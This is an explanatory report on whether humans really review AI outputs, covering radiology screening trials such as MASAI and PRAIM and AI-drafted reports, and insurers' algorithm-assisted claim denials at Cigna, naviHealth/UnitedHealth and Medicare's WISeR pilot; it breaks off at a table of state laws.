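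Researchers use such high error rates because, at one error in 500 cases, each participant would have to review 10,000 cases to see 20 errors. The prevalence effect suggests that participants catch a larger share of these frequent errors than they would of rare ones. People may also trust a system less when it keeps making mistakes. Dratsch's radiologists, who began with ten correct suggestions, did worse than most.

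Participants also have no throughput quota, and no manager discourages them from overriding the AI. The doctors in Qazi's experiment had more than 12 minutes per case, while a content moderator gets seconds. These differences should make participants more careful than reviewers at work. Other differences should make them catch fewer errors. A wrong answer in a simulation hurts no patient and leads to no lawsuit, and a doctor who is unsure cannot order another test or ask a colleague. It is therefore hard to tell whether a catch rate from an experiment is too high or too low for a particular hospital or bank.

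The catch rate also depends on which errors the researchers choose to plant. Beck and colleagues' participants would have looked fairly reliable if the only errors had been swapped digits, and very unreliable if the only errors had been misapplied rules. Comparisons within an experiment are more trustworthy than the catch rate, because the people being compared face the same errors. These comparisons support the claims that junior doctors follow wrong advice more readily and that people reject fewer outputs when a rejection takes more work. An employer that wants to know how many errors its own reviewers catch would have to plant errors in their ordinary work, as the researchers did with mammograms in the American clinic, or have someone recheck a sample of what the reviewers approved.

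## Radiology trials and everyday practice

Breast cancer screening is a good test of whether doctors still check when there is rarely anything to find. Only about six in a thousand women screened have cancer, and many of the cancers that radiologists miss are found within two years. Researchers have tested AI in screening on hundreds of thousands of women, with better results than the planted-error experiments might suggest, though radiologists in hospitals work under different conditions.

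### How radiologists work and earn

A radiologist studies a scan, compares it with any earlier ones, and signs a report that other doctors rely on. The signature covers the whole report, including any sentences that software drafted, but does not show how long the radiologist looked at the scan.

Many American practices earn a set fee for each scan and pay their radiologists partly by volume. If a practice receives $10 for a chest X-ray (an invented figure), a radiologist who takes three minutes brings in $200 an hour, and one who takes two minutes brings in $300. Public hospitals in Sweden and Britain mostly pay salaries, so radiologists there gain less from speed. A long backlog also puts them under pressure to work quickly, though.

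In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. Several studies found that the second reader raised the number of cancers detected by 4% to 14%, according to *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography*, the report of a British trial. American practices rarely use a second reader, mainly because of cost and staff shortages.

Software can show its result before the radiologist looks at the image, during the reading, or only after the radiologist has reached a conclusion. In the last case, radiologists can compare their own conclusion with the software's result, but in the mammogram experiment with false AI ratings, they saw the AI's suggestion while they were still deciding.

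### An extra fee for computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection (CAD), a forerunner of today's AI, marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether any need follow-up. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, but in 2001 radiologists used it for less than 5% of American screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD. By 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). The physician Joshua Fenton said that use "skyrocketed" after Congress required Medicare to cover CAD in 2000, Health Imaging's *AIM* reports.

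In 2003 Medicare paid $19.13 each time a clinic used CAD, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003). Of this, $15.82 was for equipment and running costs, and $3.31 was for the doctor. The clinic earned the same amount whether the radiologist studied every mark or ignored them all, and whether or not the software helped find more cancers. According to *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*, low fees had caused a shortage of radiologists willing to read mammograms, and Medicare raised the CAD payment in response.

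In 2007 Fenton and colleagues published a study of 43 facilities in three states, seven of which had introduced CAD. They found that CAD did not make diagnoses more accurate and that biopsies rose by 19.7%, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. The same article describes a competing study by Gromet, in which CAD helped single readers find more cancers with only a small increase in the number of women recalled for further tests.

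Lehman and colleagues compared about 496,000 mammograms that radiologists read with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 130,000 that they read without it. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, and raised about as many false alarms either way. The 107 radiologists who read both with and without CAD detected 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this larger gap because it comes from a subgroup, and clinics may have used CAD for harder cases. However, earlier research found that radiologists were more likely to dismiss some visible abnormalities when the software had not marked them, which could explain lower detection with CAD.

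Even on the most optimistic estimate, CAD would produce 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each additional cancer it helped find. A radiologist who dismissed every mark without looking would be right at least 99.9% of the time, regardless of any fee paid for using the software.

British screening units received no such fee. In the British trial, one reader with CAD found almost as many cancers as two readers without it. But according to *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, replacing the second reader with CAD would have cost an extra £227 to £590 per 1,000 women, depending on the size of the unit, because the equipment, training and follow-up tests cost more than the reading time saved. The British programme kept its second readers.

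By 2015 Americans were spending more than $400 million a year on CAD. That year Fenton called on Medicare to stop covering it, as Medical Xpress' *Researcher advocates ending Medicare coverage of controversial mammography tool* (2015) reported. Medicare later included CAD in the general price of a mammogram. Payment is an issue again with newer AI. *Benefits and challenges in implementation of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* cites health economists' warning that paying for each use may lead doctors to overuse AI.

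### MASAI: one reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial tested using AI to decide how much human attention each scan gets. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers without AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and first full results.

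The AI, a commercial product called Transpara, gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each of those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. Radiologists could see the score from the start. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more, but hid the marks until the radiologist chose to display them. Radiologists were instructed to do this only at the end of the reading.

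The researchers showed the scores early because of the prevalence effect. They wanted radiologists to know that cancer was more likely in some groups of scans, so that they would miss fewer cancers in high-risk scans and raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones. The researchers called this a "beneficial bias".

The last row of the table, from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, counts interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result, either before the next screening or within two years.

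| | AI-supported | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalls without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists supported by AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The difference in interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, could easily be due to chance, since the true effect might be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more, so the trial met its main goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not clearly worse.

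Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Much of this increase came from finding more cancers at screening, which raises the share even if interval cancers do not fall. With 93 interval cancers, as in the control group, instead of 82, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer women had an interval cancer. Some of the additional cancers would probably have turned up at the next screening, and finding them earlier may help, but others might never have caused harm.

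The radiologists often overrode the software, even on its strongest warnings. They were instructed to recall women in the highest-risk 1% unless the AI's finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women, rejecting about 400 of 655 warnings. They probably did not reject warnings at random, since they found many more cancers without more false alarms.

Most of the sixteen radiologists in the trial read more than 5,000 mammograms a year, so less practised readers might not do as well. The trial also cannot separate the effects of the scores, the marks and the radiologists' own care, because it had no group that relied on the AI alone.

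### PRAIM: an alert after the verdict

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women screened at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The 119 radiologists chose between an AI program from the company Vara and their ordinary software for each scan, so the study was not a randomised trial. A scan belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the program. Some of the researchers worked for Vara.

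The program tagged 59% of scans in the AI group as normal before anyone read them. For the most suspicious 1.5%, the radiologist first read the scan without help. An alert appeared only if they judged it normal, marking the suspicious area and prompting them to reconsider.

Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their verdict after 1,077 of them, or 48%. The table compares these cases with scans that the AI had tagged as normal but the radiologists still discussed at a consensus conference, the meeting that decides on recalls.

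| | Scans | Recalls | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist changed a "normal" verdict after an alert | 1,077 | 541 | 204 |
| AI tagged the scan as normal, but radiologists discussed it | 8,032 | 1,905 | 20 |

When radiologists accepted the alerts, about one case in five led to a cancer diagnosis. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers, although the other reader might have noticed some. Whether radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts depends on how many of those women later developed cancer. Concern about legal liability, as well as accuracy, may have influenced how radiologists responded to the alerts, since mock jurors are harsher on a radiologist who misses something that AI flagged.

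The normal tags probably had the opposite effect, reducing the attention radiologists gave to a scan. They spent a median of 16 seconds on scans with a normal tag, 30 seconds on those without a tag or alert and 99 seconds on those in the most suspicious group. A short reading may be sensible when the scan shows nothing, but Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may take advantage of automation bias, because radiologists who trust it will recall fewer healthy women.

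After statistical adjustment, radiologists in PRAIM found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the comparison group, a difference of 17.6%. They also recalled slightly fewer women in the AI group. Before adjustment, the difference in cancer detection was only about 8%. The adjustment was necessary because some radiologists used the AI program for scans tagged as normal and their usual software for the rest, which left more cancers in the comparison group. They switched partly because the AI program at first could not enlarge all four images of a scan at once. The researchers tested the adjustment in several ways, but relying on it makes PRAIM weaker evidence than MASAI.

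### Why screening can sustain real review

A screening programme invites women at regular intervals, so its managers know roughly how many scans to expect and can schedule enough time to read them. The scans are not urgent, so any left over from a busy day can be read the next. A hospital has much less control over how many scans it must read in a night.

A second, independent reader can catch what the first one missed. Having two readers also makes carelessness more likely to be discovered, which gives both readers more reason to check.

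Cancer registers reveal cancers even when both readers missed them. Radiologists in eastern Switzerland re-examined the original mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in 37 of them, or 31% (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*). Radiologists in such an audit learn which abnormalities they tend to miss. Without one, they would mostly hear about the healthy women they recalled, which could make them too reluctant to recall anyone.

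Germany's breast cancer screening programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, despite using two readers, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

Good organisation cannot fully explain the difference between CAD and the newer systems either. American mammography clinics have to track the outcomes of suspicious scans, yet CAD did not make their radiologists more accurate. The newer software raises far fewer false alarms, so a radiologist who looks into a warning is much more likely to find something.

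Introducing AI can remove one of the checks that made human review work. In the MASAI breast-screening trial, about 93% of women in the AI group had one human reader instead of two, so for most scans no colleague would notice if that reader became careless. A problem could still show up in the cancer register, but only years later.

### Hospitals and the time that AI saves

Hospital radiologists read many kinds of scan for many kinds of disease, and they often don't learn what happened to the patient, who may go to another hospital or recover without a clear diagnosis. Many American departments use RADPEER, a programme in which radiologists score a colleague's earlier report when they read a new scan of the same patient. This reveals some errors, but it covers only patients who return for another scan, and radiologists may be reluctant to mark down a colleague.

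A department can use the time that AI saves for longer checks, more scans or shorter working days. A department that earns a fee for each scan or has a backlog has a strong reason to choose more scans. AI saved 48,444 readings in the MASAI trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists could spend the time on more complex work with patients. A hospital that instead raises its scan quota may lose some of the accuracy that AI added, since radiologists made far more major misses in the doubled-speed experiment.

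### Reports that AI drafts

Some AI systems draft the whole report, which the radiologist then edits and signs. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of such a system at Northwestern Medicine, a hospital group in and around Chicago. The researchers compared nearly 12,000 X-rays that radiologists reported using AI drafts with the same number reported without them. The average reporting time was 160 seconds with a draft and 189 without, a reduction of about 15%. Colleagues who reviewed a sample of 800 reports found no significant difference in accuracy or writing quality.

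Laboratory studies have found larger savings. In *Value of Using a Generative AI Model in Chest Radiography Reporting* (2025), Hong and colleagues had five radiologists report on 758 chest X-rays with and without AI drafts. The drafts cut the average time per report from 34 to 20 seconds, and the radiologists detected some abnormalities more often. At that pace, a radiologist could sign about 180 reports an hour instead of 105.

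These studies show that reports were about as good on average with AI drafts, which is what matters most to patients, but they do not show how often radiologists correct a wrong draft. If a system rarely makes serious mistakes, average quality can stay high even if radiologists miss most of them. It could even rise, because the drafts may mention findings the radiologist would have overlooked.

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta et al., 2024) came closer to measuring this. GPT-4, a language model, wrote simulated draft reports, and the researchers planted one to three errors in half of them. Three radiologists took an average of 435 seconds to finish a report from these drafts, compared with 573 seconds from a standard template. The finished reports showed no significant difference in the number of clinically significant errors. That is encouraging, but with only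 three radiologists, the study could easily have missed a moderate increase. The primary-care doctors who missed about two-thirds of the errors in AI-drafted messages did much worse, perhaps partly because radiologists can check the draft against the scan.

A fluent draft can also make it harder to tell whether a radiologist checked the report thoroughly. Radiologists who dictate a report have to put each finding into words, while those who edit a draft can leave a sentence unchanged because they verified it or because they did not read it, and the signed report looks the same either way.

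### Normal scans that no radiologist reads

If radiologists spend only seconds on scans that AI marks as normal, a hospital might do better to let the AI clear those scans without them. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which can report some normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. The American Medical Association, which maintains the US billing codes for medical services, was considering a new category that would include AI tools needing no input from a doctor, according to a news digest from the Connecticut Hospital Association (2026).

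The PRAIM researchers calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans that AI tagged as normal. Radiologists' reading would have fallen by 56.7%. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the group without AI, compared with 17.6% higher in the actual study, and recalls would have been 15% lower instead of 2.5% lower.

Other programmes remove only part of the human work. A Swedish team led by Karin Dembrower tested replacing one of two readers with AI and found that one radiologist with AI did about as well as two radiologists. The senior researcher, Fredrik Strand, told AuntMinnie that AI can now replace some readings by radiologists.

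In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each scan that the AI tagged as normal. At that speed, reading all 154,891 of these scans in the AI group once would take about 1,680 hours, or 84 hours for each of the 20 cancers that doctors found among them. For the remaining scans, the figure is about 1.2 hours per cancer. Moving radiologists' time from the scans tagged as normal to the others could therefore save more lives if the extra time helped them find even a few more cancers there.

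Dropping the scans tagged normal might also make radiologists more alert through the prevalence effect, because cancer would be more common among the scans they read. Doctors found about 6 cancers per 1,000 scans in the AI group overall, but about 16 per 1,000 among the scans without a normal tag.

Pretending to review normal scans can be more dangerous than openly leaving them to AI. A hospital that believes a radiologist checks every scan may see no need to test the software regularly or to set a cautious threshold for calling a scan normal. If the radiologist approves everything without really checking, patients get neither a human review nor the precautions that an unsupervised system would need. Openly leaving the scans to AI also makes it harder to blame a doctor for a mistake that the doctor had only ten seconds to prevent.

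Defenders of human review can argue that many patients would consider its cost fair. At $150 an hour, 84 hours of reading costs $12,600 per cancer, or about $25,000 if two people read every scan. Recalling nearly 1,900 healthy women adds to that cost. AI may also have missed more than the 20 cancers, because radiologists who see a normal tag may overlook others.

Radiologists also use information that is not in the image. In MASAI's AI group, they recalled 169 women (15% of all recalls) because of symptoms the women had reported. A programme that leaves normal scans unread needs another way to act on a woman's report of a lump. Plesner and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about chest X-rays in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*. Their AI could have cleared between a quarter and half of the normal X-rays while catching at least 98% of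 the abnormal ones. But the abnormalities it missed were on average more serious than those radiologists missed, probably because radiologists knew more about the patients.

Software changes too, and the effects are hard to predict. Vara released ten updates during PRAIM, three of which changed the AI models. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of Transpara using Norwegian data. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%. The update thus helped mainly with cancers that radiologists were already finding.

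Checking a small sample of cleared scans would not reliably reveal a dangerous change. In PRAIM, doctors found 20 cancers among the scans tagged normal, or one per 7,700 scans, so a random 1% sample of those scans would probably contain none of them. A screening programme can instead check the cancer register for a rise in interval cancers, though this takes a year or two. For most other scans, hospitals have no comparable record of what they missed.

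## Health insurers' records on how denials are signed

Health insurers have no equivalent of the cancer register to show which treatments they wrongly refused, but they do count how many cases their own doctors close. Since 2023, journalists, Senate investigators and patients' lawyers have obtained some of these records. The best-documented companies are Cigna and UnitedHealth.

### Requests, denials and appeals

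American insurers decide either before or after treatment whether to pay for it. Under prior authorization, a doctor has to get the insurer's approval first, and a patient whose insurer refuses must pay, appeal or go without. In claim review, the patient has already had the treatment and usually gets a bill if the insurer refuses.

Some refusals are administrative, such as when the plan excludes dental care. Others are medical, meaning the insurer thinks the patient did not need the treatment. Many states require a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, to review a case before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Regulators expect that doctor to examine the patient's records, read the coverage policy and apply their own expertise, according to ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom. Insurers say their software can approve requests without a doctor but cannot issue a final medical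 denial.

Much of the evidence concerns Medicare Advantage, which more than half of the people eligible for Medicare now choose. Private insurers run these plans for a fixed sum per member, so they gain when they spend less on care. In 2022 they received more than 46 million prior authorization requests and denied about 7.4% in full or in part, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

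A Medicare Advantage patient who wants to appeal a denial first asks the insurer to reconsider. If the insurer refuses again, the case goes automatically to an outside reviewer that Medicare hires. After that, the patient can appeal to an administrative judge, then the Medicare Appeals Council, and finally a federal court. People insured through an employer usually appeal to the insurer and then to an independent medical reviewer.

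### Cigna's batches

In 2010 Cigna brought in Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, to look for savings. His team listed which diagnoses justify which tests and treatments. Software compares claims with the list and sets aside those that do not match. Cigna calls this process PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis.

Company documents obtained by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum show that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes a case, the same denials would have taken about 150 doctors working full-time over those two months. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

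Every month, Cigna's medical directors received a spreadsheet showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. One director, Cheryl Dopke, had 121,000 in January and February 2022. The column is headed only "PxDx", but former Cigna doctors said the figures were denials. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the figures.

Muney said Cigna wanted a faster method because of the cost of ordinary review, in which a nurse screens the claim and a medical director then examines it. A review can cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests on the PxDx list, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for those tests without reviewing the claims.

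A 2014 Cigna presentation shows how batch signing changed this. Cigna was paying every claim for an autonomic nervous system test that costs a few hundred dollars. Staff estimated that adding the test to the list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If an ordinary review cost $200, reviewing those claims properly would have cost $3.6 million, so Cigna would have done better to keep paying them. Cigna added the test, though it acknowledged in the presentation that patients would have "a negative customer experience" and might pay more themselves.

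The duty to have a doctor review each denial had protected patients in a way that lawmakers may not have intended. Each review cost the insurer money, which made small claims unprofitable to refuse, whether or not the refusal was justified. Signing denials in batches removed that cost while keeping the doctor's name on the letter.

Cigna also expected little trouble afterwards. One document estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. Suppose that four in five of them won. Cigna would then pay 4% of the claims after all and keep 96% of the savings, even if every denial had been wrong. (Many large employers pay their workers' claims themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan, so some of the savings may have gone to them.)

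Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, was among the few who persisted. In a letter signed by Dopke, Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records did not show an earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

ProPublica quotes Cigna as calling the reporting "biased and incomplete". The company said that it built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, that it was incorrect to say its doctors reject claims without examining them, and that the review happens after treatment, so nobody loses care. In a court filing, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it both to pay for cheap, common tests and to decide whether certain services were medically necessary.

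The same list can speed up payment and deny claims in bulk. Cigna is also right that PxDx does not stop a treatment that has already happened, although a patient who has paid for one test may skip the next. The records do not show how many of the denials were wrong. Doctors do order unnecessary tests, and a well-made list might catch mostly those. But in 1.2 seconds, the reviewing doctor could not tell a sound denial from a mistaken one, so any accuracy the process had came from the list.

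### "Pushes the button"

Several patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. They argued that software had decided what was medically necessary, although their insurance documents promised that a medical director would decide. Cigna replied that the complaint itself described doctors using the software, so a medical director had made the decisions.

Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading in March 2025, in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language, even assuming Cigna had considerable freedom to interpret the plan.

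Drozd was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he had to accept the plaintiffs' factual claims and decide only whether they would amount to a breach. He did not find that Cigna's doctors had merely pushed a button. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also concluded that three of the six patients' insurance claims had never gone through PxDx, based on a Cigna medical officer's evidence that the patients had not contradicted. The remaining claim for breach of duty could lead to an order changing how Cigna reviews claims, though federal benefits law limits the money patients can recover.

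By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides then proposed that the patients file their request to represent a wider class on 29 October 2026 and that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027. An earlier order set the trial for November 2027. A similar class action against Cigna, *Snyder*, is under way in Connecticut.

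### naviHealth's predicted discharge dates

After a stroke or a broken hip, an older patient may need several weeks of rehabilitation in a nursing home. Medicare Advantage insurers hire naviHealth to manage this care. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the insurer UnitedHealthcare, bought naviHealth in 2020. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a patient's age, diagnosis, living situation and physical abilities with a database of six million earlier patients to predict how long the patient will stay.

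Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, describe how an insurer could treat the prediction as a deadline. The software predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a broken shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still could not dress or use the toilet without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

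At naviHealth, a case manager runs the software, gathers the records and either argues for more time or recommends a denial. A company doctor makes the final decision. Internal documents show that in 2022 case managers were supposed to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the predicted total. The limit fell to less than 1% for 2023.

The company calculated this across all of a manager's patients, so a short stay could offset a long one. Still, a manager with 27 patients, each predicted to stay 17 days, would have had fewer than five extra days to share among them. One manager who spoke to STAT had 27 patients, and in one recent week had 40, which leaves about an hour per patient in a 40-hour week.

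Former case managers told Ross and Herman that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her partly for missing it and partly for late paperwork. UnitedHealth said naviHealth neither used the tool to deny care nor gave staff incentives to do so. It said medical directors decide according to Medicare's criteria. It also said the target was one of several measures, based on company-wide data and never applied to an individual patient's care.

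Both accounts could be partly true. The documented target applied to case managers, and a doctor may well have made every denial without having a target. But the doctor relied on a file prepared by a case manager who had a reason not to request more days. In 2021, when staff complained that one doctor kept overruling their requests to extend care, a supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager at naviHealth told STAT that the company was unaware of the complaint and trains its doctors to read everything. A rule that protects only the judgment of the person who signs would not address pressure on the staff who prepare the file.

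Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. Only a contract claim much like the one against Cigna survives. It rests on insurance documents that said physicians and clinical staff would decide claims. UnitedHealth wanted to disclose evaluations only of its medical directors. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, required it to hand over records of evaluations, pay and discipline for care coordinators as well, going back to November 2017. The order did not require UnitedHealth to disclose nH Predict's source code, and it left open whether the software decides coverage.

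According to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the parties were arguing in August 2026 over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, and the expert reports and the request to certify a class were still to come. No court has yet ruled on whether the targets led to wrongful denials.

### UnitedHealthcare's rising denial rate

The Senate investigators obtained more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care (in nursing homes, rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals) rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. The company's overall denial rate barely changed, so the public figures did not show the increase.

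| UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage requests | Denied in 2019 | Denied in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Post-acute care | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Nursing homes only | 1.4% | 12.6% |
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |

The table counts refusals to admit a patient, whereas the staff targets concerned how long patients stayed once admitted. The increase may therefore not be due to nH Predict, even though naviHealth took over this work for UnitedHealthcare in 2021. UnitedHealthcare told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the tool made no decisions about admission, but a naviHealth presentation from January 2022 described staff using it to find the "optimal" placement. The company called that document mistaken.

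In the Minnesota case, a company witness also declared that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term hospitals. The combined refusal rate was 22.7%, so UnitedHealthcare must have refused requests for those hospitals far more often than requests for nursing homes. If the declaration is accurate, nH Predict cannot explain those refusals.

In April 2021, a UnitedHealthcare committee approved another tool, Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, which points a doctor or nurse to the relevant evidence in a patient's file. In tests, it had shortened a review by six to ten minutes. According to the committee's minutes, the tool could never justify a decision by itself, and the reviewer had to verify the evidence. Spending less time hunting for a document doesn't harm the patient, but a reviewer who reads only the highlighted passages may miss the reason to approve.

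The same committee discussed a model that approves some requests automatically and sends the rest to staff. In tests, staff worked faster and denied more requests. According to the minutes, the extra denials were due to evidence against approval that the original review had missed. An independent reviewer would have to recheck a sample of the new denials to find out whether this is correct.

All three insurers had a financial reason to scrutinise this kind of care. In 2022 an average nursing home stay cost traditional Medicare about $14,650, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of care at home. CVS calculated that it had saved more than $660 million in 2018 by denying requests for inpatient care. It later tested a model designed to maximise approvals and found that the model approved too many cases that the company thought should be denied. Staff labelled these "Mistake" approvals. CVS also considered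 requiring prior authorization less often but decided that the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

As the economic models predict, the companies looked for the errors that cost them money. One apparent exception is a UnitedHealthcare working group, which in December 2022 discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and win. Its stated aim was to make the right decision earlier, but correcting only the denials likely to be appealed would help patients who know how to contest them and do nothing for the others.

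### Who appeals, and who wins

Patients appealed fewer than 10% of Medicare Advantage insurers' denials in 2022. According to KFF, a health-policy research organisation, patients and doctors appealed a little under 12% of denials in 2023 and 2024, and insurers reversed about four in five of the denials that were appealed.

A reversal rate of four in five on appeal can overstate the share of all denials that are wrong, because contested cases tend to be the strongest or best documented. An insurer may also give in because fighting an appeal would cost more than the treatment. The original complaint against UnitedHealth nevertheless treats a reversal rate of over 90% as the error rate of nH Predict.

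Government inspectors avoided this problem by examining a sample of denials from 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. They found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's rules and should have been approved. That is far below the four in five appeals that succeed, but it amounts to 130 wrong denials in every 1,000. At recent rates, patients would appeal about 120 of those 1,000 denials and win about 96 times, in some cases because of new documents rather than an error, so many wrong denials would stand.

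Patients who win an appeal may be denied again. Gary Bent, a retired physics professor recovering from brain surgery, had naviHealth's decision to stop payment reversed twice in July 2022, his widow told Ross and Herman. A third denial arrived days later, and the family lost that appeal. He went home with a fever and was back in hospital the next day with bacterial meningitis. His case would appear in the statistics as two successful appeals and one justified denial.

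### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which pays doctors directly, has rarely required prior authorization. On 1 January 2026 it began a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six technology companies use AI to help review requests for services the government considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections in the spine. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that a human clinician must review every denial.

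The companies earn money when Medicare does not pay. According to CMS, which runs the programme, if a doctor skips prior authorization and a company later refuses the claim, the company receives a percentage of what Medicare would have paid, after a discount and an adjustment for how accurate and prompt its reviews are. It loses the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), CMS believes that this gives companies no reason to deny too much, because it monitors denials and pays less if it finds deficiencies. How well that works depends on how many errors CMS finds. Suppose, for illustration, that a company gets $100 for each denial, that patients appeal 12% of wrong denials and always win, and that the company loses the $100 when they do. The company, which employs the clinician who has to check the denial, then keeps an average of $88 from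 a wrong denial and gets nothing for a correct approval, unless the adjustment for accuracy makes up the difference.

*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises the first study of the programme's results, by Neprash and Barnett. In the first six months, steroid injections in the spine fell by about 15% compared with other states, and other targeted services by about 20%. Services outside the programme did not change significantly. The data include patients with insurance other than Medicare, so the drop among Medicare patients may have been larger.

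These figures do not show whether patients lost treatment they needed, and a decline can occur without any denials. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours to get an injection for back pain. He made one extra trip because of the new rules, but when the clinic asked him to come again to fill out a form, he stayed at home.

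The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for records of the programme and obtained about 1,000 pages describing delays, denials and reports of harm to patients (Cohen, 2026, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*). Hanson reports that a later batch contains letters CMS sent between January and March to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable denial patterns. CMS was evidently watching the companies and intervened within weeks, but complaints and backlogs are easier to notice than a clinician who signs too quickly. The fall in injections would also look the same whether clinicians reviewed denials carefully or not at all.

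### Which laws could expose a 1.2-second review

Before the recent wave of AI laws, California required a competent licensed physician or other health professional to make medical denials, and its insurance rules called for a "thorough, fair and objective investigation". Dave Jones, a former state insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that it was hard to imagine how a review lasting seconds could comply. Maryland's regulator said that medical directors who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying with that state's law. Neither state had discovered the software, PxDx, on its own, although Cigna had used it for more than a decade.

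Several states have since passed more specific laws.

| Law | What it requires for a medical denial | What the regulator can see |
|---|---|---|
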